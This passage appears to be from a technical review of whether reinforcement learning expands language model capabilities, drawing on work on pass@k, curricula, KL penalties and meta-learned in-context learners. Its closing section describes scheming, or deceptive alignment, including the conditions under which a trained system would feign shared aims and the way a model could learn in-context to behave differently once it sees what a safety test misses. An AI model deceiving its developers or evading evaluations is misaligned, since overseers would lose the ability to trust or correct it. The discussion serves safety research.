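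The difference may come from how often the first attempts succeeded. Yuan and colleagues started RL with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. If a model gets through each link between two steps 10% of the time, it completes a pair once in 10 attempts and a chain of five steps once in 10,000. RL that starts with the longer chains might find no successes to reinforce, even if the model is equally capable in both experiments.

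*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a more general negative result from program synthesis, with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. SFT gave the models their ability to combine operations, and RL maintained that ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. A handful of SFT examples was enough to teach it if the model could not solve them by a shortcut, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

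Training on combinations can also improve the parts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* used string tasks modelled on those of Yuan and colleagues and found that RL on compound problems worked as well as direct training on single functions when the model had to apply just one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks improved individual skills, while training on individual skills helped less with composition. These results are some evidence against the claim about parts. A model may be able to perform a step only inside a longer routine, and RL can then teach it to perform that step separately.

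### Partial credit when every attempt fails

If every response in a group fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got past this by rewarding partly correct programs. Their task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. A program can remove the colour at the front of a robot's tape and route the robot according to that colour, or add a colour to the end.

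In the most studied family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training it with GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test case were rewarded.

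Sun and colleagues then changed the reward to the share of tests passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fully correct programs stayed below 0.01% of responses. They then switched back to the strict reward. The model solved less than 1% of puzzles for about 450 more steps before its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

They call the jump "grokking" (sudden generalisation after long training) and describe it as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. But the slow growth of rare successes would produce much the same curve. With exact gradients and a strict reward, a policy that starts with a success rate of 0.01% stays below 1% for about 99% of the training time it takes to reach 50%. The run generated 768 responses per step, so a success rate of 0.01% would give about one success every 13 steps. The model may have found the strategy long before RL made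 it common enough to notice.

The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, but its average success rate on the test puzzles could still have been as high as about 0.02%. The failure of ordinary GRPO is nevertheless good evidence that the solutions were out of reach in practice. Staged rewards brought them within reach without any worked solutions from outside, which makes this the clearest refutation of the claim about reach.

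It is less clear whether the base model already had the component skills. Its programs passed some tests, so it could at least use the language. Its training data probably also covered finite-state machines, for which recognising a pattern in a sequence is a standard exercise. Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles need distinctive strategies because the language offers so few operations. Qu's protocol requires measuring the component skills before RL, which Sun and colleagues did not do, so their result can't settle the question.

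Partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. Partial credit may have caused the model to get stuck on a crude rule, since such a rule can pass many tests.

Sun and colleagues also used RL to train the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, covering six separate features such as gravity or a rotating container. The model then solved 60% to 70% of problems with some new pairs of features, up from almost none. This contrasts with *OMEGA*, and they suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can merge their modules. Success stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

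### Curricula

A curriculum orders the training problems so that each stage makes the next one easier to learn. Sun and colleagues tried this as an alternative to partial credit. After some basic puzzles, one model practised matching regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and another practised treating the tape as a binary number. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult. When the models moved on to the pattern puzzles, the first learned to solve nearly all of them, while the second continued to solve few. A curriculum therefore has to include practice on something the target task uses, and for many tasks nobody knows what that is.

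Cai and colleagues chose training problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them, which they measured in each of three rounds by sampling up to 256 responses per problem. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher model to problems that were unsolved or took more than 32 attempts. After that, they trained it with GRPO on problems in a difficulty range chosen from the same measurements.

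The curriculum was tested with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH500 and two years of AIME. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the base versions left 538 problems unsolved within 256 attempts. The models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, a split too uneven to be due to chance alone.

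However, the results don't show that RL achieved this. The teacher's solutions introduced text that the models had not written, and Cai and colleagues did not test the effect of those solutions without RL. A few dozen examples are probably too few to teach much mathematics, but they could teach a model to finish its answers and present them properly.

The low scores of some base models make that more likely. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt and 78.2% in 256. A tight limit on response length could cause such scores, and the paper does not report its limit. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR without a teacher raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. Some pass@1 scores also differ between the paper's tables. The curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B scores 63.9% on MATH500 in one and 46.1%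 in another.

If the gains hold up, they refute the claim about reach at 256 samples for the whole procedure. But a problem unsolved after 256 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 1%, so many of these problems may have been only slightly out of reach. The study provides little evidence about the procedure's parts, since the teacher may have supplied some of them.

### Long training with a moving reference model

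A developer can loosen a KL penalty during training by replacing the reference model with the current policy and continuing. If each stage reaches its optimum, the first multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(r/β), and the next multiplies the result by the same factor again. After n stages,

π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(n·r(y)/β),

which is the optimum of a single stage with a penalty of β/n. With β = 0.2 and a base success rate of 0.0001, the optimal success rate is 1.5% after one stage, 69% after two and 99.7% after three.

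NVIDIA used such resets in the ProRL recipe, which *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and took roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. It used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with partial credit for the programming tasks and puzzles. The developers split training into eight runs and replaced the reference model when performance fell or stopped improving. When they simply extended the first run, scores on a set of programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset allowed training to continue.

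The resets probably helped more by stabilizing training than by letting the policy move further from the base model. With β = 0.0001, a change of 20 nats lowers the reward by only 0.002, so the penalty allows almost any success rate even within a single stage. But *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term could come to dominate the training loss. This may be because the formula used to estimate KL grows with the ratio of a token's probability under the reference model to its probability under the policy, so a few tokens that the policy has made very unlikely can produce a huge estimate.

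Average scores rose from the starting model's by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. On some harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress. The developers attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge and suggest more fine-tuning data. Their explanation is consistent with the idea that RL needs a model to have the necessary skills and knowledge already.

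*Scaling Up RL* does not compare pass@k before and after training. Wu and colleagues found that a later ProRL model became able to solve far fewer questions than it lost the ability to solve. The results of long training therefore refute the claim about reach only for particular tasks, such as the larger graph-colouring puzzles, and only with fewer samples than the thousands the base model needed to solve them.

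### Text that the model did not write

In an agent's episode, the model writes the actions and the environment supplies the observations. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probability for each action a and the environment's probability for each observation o, given the history h up to that point:

P(episode) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · Π E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

The environment's part is the same for the current policy and the base model, so it cancels when one divides the two probabilities. The KL divergence between them therefore counts only the actions:

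KL(π‖π0) = E[ Σ ln(π(aₜ | hₜ) / π0(aₜ | hₜ)) ],

where the average runs over episodes of the current policy. An observation adds nothing to this sum itself, however unlikely the model would have been to write it.

Suppose a task requires a random key of twelve lowercase letters that is stored in a file. A model that has to guess the key succeeds about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, and a policy that always wrote the key without reading the file would be 39 nats from the base model. If the model can open files, and it opens the right one in 1% of episodes and then copies the key correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds in 0.9% of episodes. About one in seven groups of sixteen episodes then contains a success, and a policy that always succeeds is 4.7 nats from the base model.

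This example is consistent with the claim about reach, because a base model with the same tools would already succeed occasionally. A fair pass@k comparison therefore requires giving both models the same tools. If the evaluator samples the base model without them, RL will seem to have added abilities that come from the environment.

The effect grows with the number of turns. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so once RL has made a useful first action common, the agent regularly reaches situations that the base model almost never reached. The model may respond well there from the start, and RL can reinforce those responses if the agent acts on what it sees and this leads to a reward. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* notes that an agent must arrange its tool calls so that each result determines the next step, and recommends training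 on whole workflows instead of separate calls.

Sun and colleagues tried a simple form of feedback in the Manufactoria experiment. When a program failed, they inserted the failing test cases at the end of the response and let the model continue. When they combined this with replaying earlier successes, the jump in performance came earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing the tests it failed.

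Hints in the prompt work similarly, but the model usually has to solve problems without them later. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.0001 to 0.3, nearly every group of sixteen responses contains both successes and failures. But the update strengthens solutions that follow the hint, and performance without the hint improves only if the learning carries over, and only to that extent. Training can instead remove the hint from the prompt before updating on the successful responses, as Yuan and colleagues did with the code of their functions.

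Before that first stage of their experiment, the model had no way to know what func_16 did, so it lacked even the parts. Afterwards, it could apply the function from its name alone. This refutes the claims about both reach and parts, but only for SFT on responses written with outside help, not for RL. An agent trained with RL could in principle acquire facts about its environment similarly, if the same facts recur across episodes and knowing them in advance earns more reward.

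### How far RL has moved the largest models

Developers of frontier models publish very little about how far RL has moved their models from the base models in KL divergence. The public evidence is mostly descriptive. Mistral's developers mentioned substantial divergence, and DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. *Scaling Up RL* includes detailed curves for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, but they measure KL from the reference model. Each reset replaces that model, so the curves do not give the total distance from the start.

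Strange reasoning text is a sign of drift but a poor guide to new abilities. Suppose a base model switches language once in 10,000 tokens and RL raises this to once in 100. That adds about 0.036 nats of KL per token, or 181 nats over a response of 5,000 tokens. Raising the chance of success from one in 10,000 to certainty takes only 9.2 nats. A harmless habit can therefore move a model much farther in KL than a large gain in ability. A published KL total would be informative only if the developer also reported how much of it came from wording and how much from the steps that determine whether an answer is right.

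## Whether these limits rule out a new learned learner

Researchers have known since 2016 that RL can build a learned learner, a procedure for learning within an episode, in a small network with no pretraining. It is much less clear whether RL does so in a language model, which can learn in context before RL starts.

### How meta-reinforcement learning works

Two groups published the basic method in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The network receives its last action and the reward that followed, along with anything it observes. Training then repeats three steps:

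1. The software draws a new task from a family of related tasks and clears the hidden state.
2. The network acts for a fixed period without any change to its weights. In the version by Duan and colleagues, this period can span several episodes of the same task, and the hidden state carries over between them.
3. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole period.

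The network can't know at the start which task it has, so it earns more if early rewards influence its later actions. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewarding the total over several episodes implicitly rewards quick exploration, because the network can use what it learns in later episodes. After training, researchers freeze the weights and give the network new tasks, so any improvement within a task must come from the hidden state.

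The name RL² refers to using one RL algorithm to learn another. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if training reaches its optimum, the network imitates the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the best possible policy for an agent that knows how the tasks are distributed but not which one it has been given.

### A two-armed bandit

A bandit is a set of slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. One version that Wang and colleagues used has two arms, one that pays out 75% of the time and one that pays out 25% of the time. The better arm is chosen at random for each episode of 100 pulls.

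A success on arm 1 is three times as likely if arm 1 is the better arm, and a failure on arm 2 is equally strong evidence for arm 1. An ideal learner therefore needs to track only one number, n, adding 1 after a success on arm 1 or a failure on arm 2 and subtracting 1 after the opposite results. The odds that arm 1 is better are then 3ⁿ to 1.

Suppose the learner pulls arm 1 and gets a payout. Now n = 1, so it pulls arm 1 again. That pull fails, which brings n back to 0, and the learner tries arm 2. Arm 2 fails too, so n = 1 again and the learner returns to arm 1. Over an episode, this policy chooses the worse arm about twice on average and earns about 74, compared with 50 for picking arms at random and 75 for knowing the better arm from the start.

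Exploration matters more when the arms are independent. Suppose a learner knows that arm 1 pays out 60% of the time and has never tried arm 2, whose rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With one pull left, arm 1 is the better choice. With ten pulls left, the learner can try arm 2 once, then stay with it if it pays out or switch to arm 1 if it doesn't. This earns 6.2 payouts on average, compared with 6.0 for always choosing arm 1. The best action therefore depends on how many pulls remain as well as on past rewards.

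Wang and colleagues trained small networks on 20,000 bandit episodes with independent arms and then froze the weights. On new bandits, the networks did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but worse than the Gittins index, which is close to optimal. Networks that did not receive the reward as an input performed at chance.

Duan and colleagues found similar results with more arms. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 on average, the Gittins index 82.8 and random choice 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7. But when Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it matched the index, so the network could represent a better learner than the one RL produced.

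### How the learner can differ from its training algorithm

In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, each episode allows five pulls on a choice of eleven arms. One arm gives a small reward but reveals which of the others gives a reward of 5. The remaining nine give 1 each. Pulling the informative arm first and then the best arm four times yields a total reward of 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for searching the other arms one by one. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then went straight to the best one, while Thompson sampling and UCB don't use the information that arm provides.

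The result was more surprising in a two-stage task, where one action usually leads to room A and sometimes to room B, and a second action does the reverse. When the trained network took the action that usually leads to B, ended up in A by chance and got a reward there, it switched to the action that usually leads to A. A learner that repeats rewarded actions would have stayed with its first choice. The network switched as a planner would, even though the RL algorithm that trained it does no planning. Wang and colleagues caution that other strategies could produce the same pattern of choices.

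The learned procedure also worked on unfamiliar inputs. The network had to choose between two pictures, one of which earned a reward throughout the episode. From the second choice on, it always selected the rewarded picture, even in tests with pictures that were not used in training.

### The case for reweighting

Before RL starts, a language model can already learn in context. It can pick up patterns from examples, copy a method that worked earlier in the text and reason about why an attempt failed. These abilities earn some reward from the first update, so RL can strengthen them immediately, but it can strengthen a new procedure only once some early form of that procedure earns a reward. When several methods succeed, policy gradient tends to favour those that the base model already uses most.

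A model also gains less from finding a better method if it already has one that works fairly well. Suppose its pretrained habits earn 70 in the first bandit, while keeping the count n earns 74. Counting then has an advantage of 4 over the habits, compared with 24 over random choice. If training followed the exact policy gradient and the model had only two methods to choose between, counting would take six times as long to replace the habits as to replace random choice, starting from the same probability.

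This argument is much weaker for tasks on which the model's existing way of learning fails, because training favors methods close to the base model only among those that succeed.

### The case for a new learner

The RL² networks began with random weights and trained entirely on their own samples, so on-policy sampling cannot by itself prevent RL from building a new learner. A limit on the size of each update doesn't prevent it either. Duan and colleagues used the TRPO algorithm to limit the average KL divergence in each update to 0.01 nats, and the network still became a capable bandit player within 1,000 updates. The networks had no penalty for moving away from their starting point, so these experiments don't show what a strong penalty would do.

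The bandit example shows that KL divergence from the base model can reveal little about whether a policy learns. If the base policy chooses between two arms with equal probability, every deterministic policy is 100 ln 2 ≈ 69 nats away from it over 100 pulls. This includes both the ideal learner and a policy that always pulls arm 1 and learns nothing. Premise 4 of the original argument, that a new learner lies far from the base model, therefore doesn't distinguish learners from other policies at the same distance.

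A learner can also develop gradually, because each improvement raises the expected reward. The rule "repeat an arm after a payout and switch after a failure" earns about 62 in the first bandit. A network that follows this rule on 10% of its pulls, and otherwise chooses at random, earns about 51 and is only 0.5 nats from the random policy. Expected reward rises in proportion to how often the network follows the rule, so the policy gradient points towards using past rewards from the start, and training doesn't depend on a rare complete success. Remembering more than the last result then raises the total from 62 towards 74.

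Some learners have no such gradual path. Pulling the informative arm loses reward unless the network can already use the clue. A random network gets past this problem easily because it has only eleven choices, so it pulls the informative arm and then the best one in about one of every 121 pairs of pulls. In a task that requires long text or many precise actions, a similar coincidence could be too rare to happen in training.

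### What a strong pretrained start changes

A randomly initialized network choosing among a few actions tries each about equally often, whereas a pretrained language model makes sensible-looking actions likely and strange ones very unlikely. This helps if the useful experiment looks sensible, but makes discovery harder if it requires behavior that rarely appears in the training text. In most of their bandit training, Wang and colleagues also rewarded varied choices at first and slowly removed this bonus. A language model trained without such a bonus may settle on its familiar strategies sooner.

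Pretraining supplies parts that a new learner can use, as well as a method that competes with it. In the bandit task, RL might only have to make the model reliably compare its results and keep a running total. If the base model can do both but almost never combines them, the resulting learner is new if "new" means beyond the base model's reach in practice, but not if it means built from new parts.

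A pretrained start could make a new learner easier to find, since random starts are unreliable. In the picture task, only 43% of training runs reached the highest performance with the better of two network designs, and 26% did with the simpler one. Duan and colleagues also found that results varied widely between random starts when they trained an agent to navigate mazes.

### Training a language model across attempts

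Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, applied the same idea to Qwen3-8B. They used the model's thinking mode, so their base model had already been post-trained. Their method, ORBIT, gives the model three attempts at the same task and keeps the full record of earlier attempts in its context. The reward is the number of successful attempts. They trained with GRPO for 100 updates, without a KL penalty, on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack.

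They then tested the model on two games that were not in the training set. In Maze, it has to find a goal while seeing only its immediate surroundings. In Mastermind, it has to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. For comparison, they trained a model on the same five games with a reward for single attempts.

| Result with Qwen3-8B | Base model | Single-attempt RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
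| Maze: success on third attempt | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind: success on third attempt | 27% | 21% | 59% |
| New maze positions visited on second attempt, after failing the first | 1.64 | 4.11 | 4.69 |
| New maze positions visited on third attempt, after failing twice | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

With ORBIT, success rose from each attempt to the next in both games, while with single-attempt RL it levelled off or fell. Since both models trained on the same games, the difference is good evidence that rewarding the whole series of attempts improved the model's use of its earlier experience, but not strong evidence that RL built a new learner.

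One reason is that the test games are more familiar than they seem. Mastermind is much like Wordle, which was in the training set, because in both games the player uses feedback on guesses to find a hidden sequence. Pretraining text also contains plenty of advice about mazes and Mastermind.

Success on the third attempt can also come from copying. Each task stays the same for all three attempts, so a model that finds the hidden sequence once can write it again. This is a useful way to learn from experience, but pretrained models can already copy from context. The exploration figures exclude such copying because they count only cases where the earlier attempts failed. On the second attempt, however, single-attempt RL increased exploration by about four fifths as much as ORBIT did.

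The small amount of training also suggests that ORBIT relied heavily on abilities the model already had. At 64 series of attempts per update, 100 updates come to 6,400 series. By comparison, Wang and colleagues used two million pulls to teach a small network to play two-armed bandits. A model could hardly have learned a general method for learning new games from text in 6,400 series unless pretraining and earlier post-training had supplied most of that method.

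Lin and colleagues also trained models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models improved most on the third attempt, and success on the first attempt sometimes fell at 14 billion. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models use the first attempt to gather information, which a reward for the whole series encourages. But for this comparison they selected each model's best checkpoint by third-attempt success on the test games, which would favour this pattern.

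### Whether models use rewards in context

An RL² network has to use the rewards it receives, since it performs at chance without them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models also use their rewards. They had Qwen-3.5-9B attempt the same task many times, with up to ten earlier attempts and their rewards in its context. The tasks came from two programming benchmarks and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

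The model did better with this record than without it. Kwon and colleagues then flipped the rewards, so that the best attempts had the lowest scores, and the model still improved nearly as much. Random rewards, or none, gave about the same results as true ones.

A closer test of the programming tasks showed that the model mostly copies earlier programs. When its context contained ten earlier programs without rewards, 34.3% of its new programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% when it saw only the problem. It reproduced the best program 1.8% of the time without rewards, 3.0% of the time with true rewards and 1.6% of the time when that program's reward was flipped. Rewards moved the model's choices in the right direction, but only slightly. Moving the best program to the end of the context raised the rate much more, to 13.2%.

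Kwon and colleagues also compared six models on programming tasks, using the same earlier attempts in every condition. They classed only 14 of 360 combinations of model and task as sensitive to rewards. This count is probably too low, because the classification treats a tie as insensitivity and many scores seem to have tied. The model improved in 147 cases. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still beat both random and flipped ones in at least a third of those cases, or about 49.

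The tasks are also a weak test of learning from rewards. A model can often judge a program by reading it, so the score adds little information, whereas in a bandit the reward is the only evidence about which arm is better. In ScienceWorld, the prompt required a single action with no explanation, so the model could not reason in writing about past results.

None of this contradicts Lin and colleagues. Kwon and colleagues did not train their models, and they explicitly exclude models trained for in-context RL. The developers of the commercial models they tested have not published enough to rule out some training across repeated attempts, but nothing suggests these models had training like ORBIT's. Lin and colleagues did not flip or remove rewards in their main experiments, and much of the useful feedback in their test games comes from the game's responses, such as a wall in the maze, rather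 than from a score.

The result complicates the case for reweighting. If pretrained in-context learning mainly copies earlier attempts, then a learner that follows rewards is not just that procedure used more often. But the models responded slightly to rewards in the right direction, so RL would have something to amplify.

### Why training might settle on a learner

Theory partly explains why ordinary RL would produce a learning procedure. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) studies networks that predict a state's value, which is the total future reward from that state, with later rewards counting for less. The network receives a description of how states lead to one another and the reward each one gives.

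Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard way to estimate such values. If state s gives reward R and leads to state s′, TD learning moves the current estimate v(s) towards R + γv(s′), where γ is the discount on later rewards. Earlier work by the same group had found weights with which each layer of a simplified Transformer performs one such update. The network then learns values during a forward pass, without any change to its weights.

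Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove that, with these weights, the prediction approaches the true value and the average training update approaches zero as the number of layers grows. The weights therefore minimise the paper's loss, which is the size of that average update. The proof doesn't show that training reaches these weights from a different starting point. In experiments with 30 layers and 20,000 training tasks, however, training did reach them, apart from some noise. This happened even when the outer training used complete observed returns instead of TD learning, so the network was not just imitating the algorithm that trained it.

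*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar result for a one-layer network that writes out intermediate results. Each written step performs one TD update on the data in the context, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step until the amount of data limits it. The weights for this consist mostly of zeros and a few simple blocks, and training on 5,000 tasks produced nearly the same pattern on average over ten runs. This suggests that a network that can write out intermediate results may need only a small mechanism to become a learner.

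Neither paper comes close to settling the question for language models. Their networks use linear attention and predict values without choosing actions, so training doesn't depend on first sampling a useful action to reinforce. The networks also have no pretrained learner that could compete with the new one.

### Tests that would separate the two accounts

The most direct test would be to give the base model and its RL-trained version identical records of past pulls in a bandit, then reverse the rewards and measure how often each model changes its choice. If the base model already responds correctly but inconsistently, and RL makes the response reliable, this supports reweighting. If the base model doesn't respond under any reasonable prompt and the trained model responds strongly, a new learner becomes more plausible. The reward must be the only clue to the correct choice, which was not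 true of the programming tasks.

Researchers could also use tasks whose rules they generate at random, so that pretraining cannot have covered them. Success on new rules would not be enough to show that RL had produced a new learner, because a general learner from pretraining might handle them. The rules would also need to contain some regularity that familiar strategies miss, like the informative arm. Researchers could then train copies of one base model on families of tasks with different regularities. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on linked arms, where one arm's rate determines the other's, did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent ones. If the copies of the language model also specialised in this way, RL would at least have shaped the assumptions they use when learning.

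Sampling the base model on single attempts would miss a procedure that works across several attempts. Evaluators need to let the base model make the whole series of attempts, with a record of its earlier ones in context and the same tools as the trained model. Even then, a failure to produce a good series would not show that the base model lacks the parts of the procedure, since it may make each decision fairly often but almost never make all of them in one series.

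A more informative test would be to give the base model the RL-trained model's first two attempts and let it make the third. If the base model does as well as the trained model, RL has mainly improved how the model gathers information. If it does much worse with the same information, RL has changed how the model uses that information.

Researchers could also identify the components that the base model needs for in-context learning and disable them in both the base model and the trained model. These probably include induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If the trained model still adapts when the base model no longer does, it probably has another mechanism. If both stop adapting, the result is harder to interpret, because a new learner could still depend on the disabled components.

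Finally, researchers could run the same RL from base models that differ in how well they learn in context, including one with random weights. If the weaker models never catch up, even with long training, RL probably depends on what pretraining supplied. If they do, RL can build the missing procedure. The models would need to understand the tasks equally well, or a weak model might fail because it can't follow the rules. Lin and colleagues' larger models gained more, but this doesn't settle the question because larger models tend to be better both at learning in context and at everything else the games require.

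### What scheming requires

Scheming means pretending to share the developers' aims in order to pursue different ones later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave an influential account of how this could arise, under the name deceptive alignment. The paper is about trained networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning they search possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. That objective may differ from the one that training rewards.

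They argue that such a system would have a reason to deceive its developers under three conditions. Its objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. It must understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, for example when training stops.

A learned learner can be new without meeting these conditions. A network can count payouts in a bandit without representing its own training or having an aim beyond the current episode. Even the network that acted like a planner in the two-stage task may not have searched over plans. RL² also clears the hidden state between tasks and rewards only what happens within each task, so training doesn't directly encourage aims that extend beyond the task. However, it doesn't remove such an aim if the network's behaviour in training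 stays the same.

Scheming also doesn't require RL to build a new learner. The conditions for scheming concern the system's aims and understanding, whichever stage of training produced them. If pretraining had already supplied the necessary ability to plan and deceive, and RL made planning and deceiving together common, with aims that stayed stable across situations, reweighting would be enough to produce a schemer. But evidence that RL only reweights wouldn't show that this has happened. A model can write a deceptive character without having any lasting aim of its own, and RL may make other behaviour more common instead.

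A learner of either origin creates a practical problem for safety tests, because it could learn from feedback during an episode how it is scored and adjust its behaviour without any change to its weights. A model that behaves well on a first attempt might behave differently on the tenth, after learning which actions the test doesn't catch. To detect this, evaluators have to observe the model over long series of attempts and vary the feedback to see whether its behaviour changes in response.
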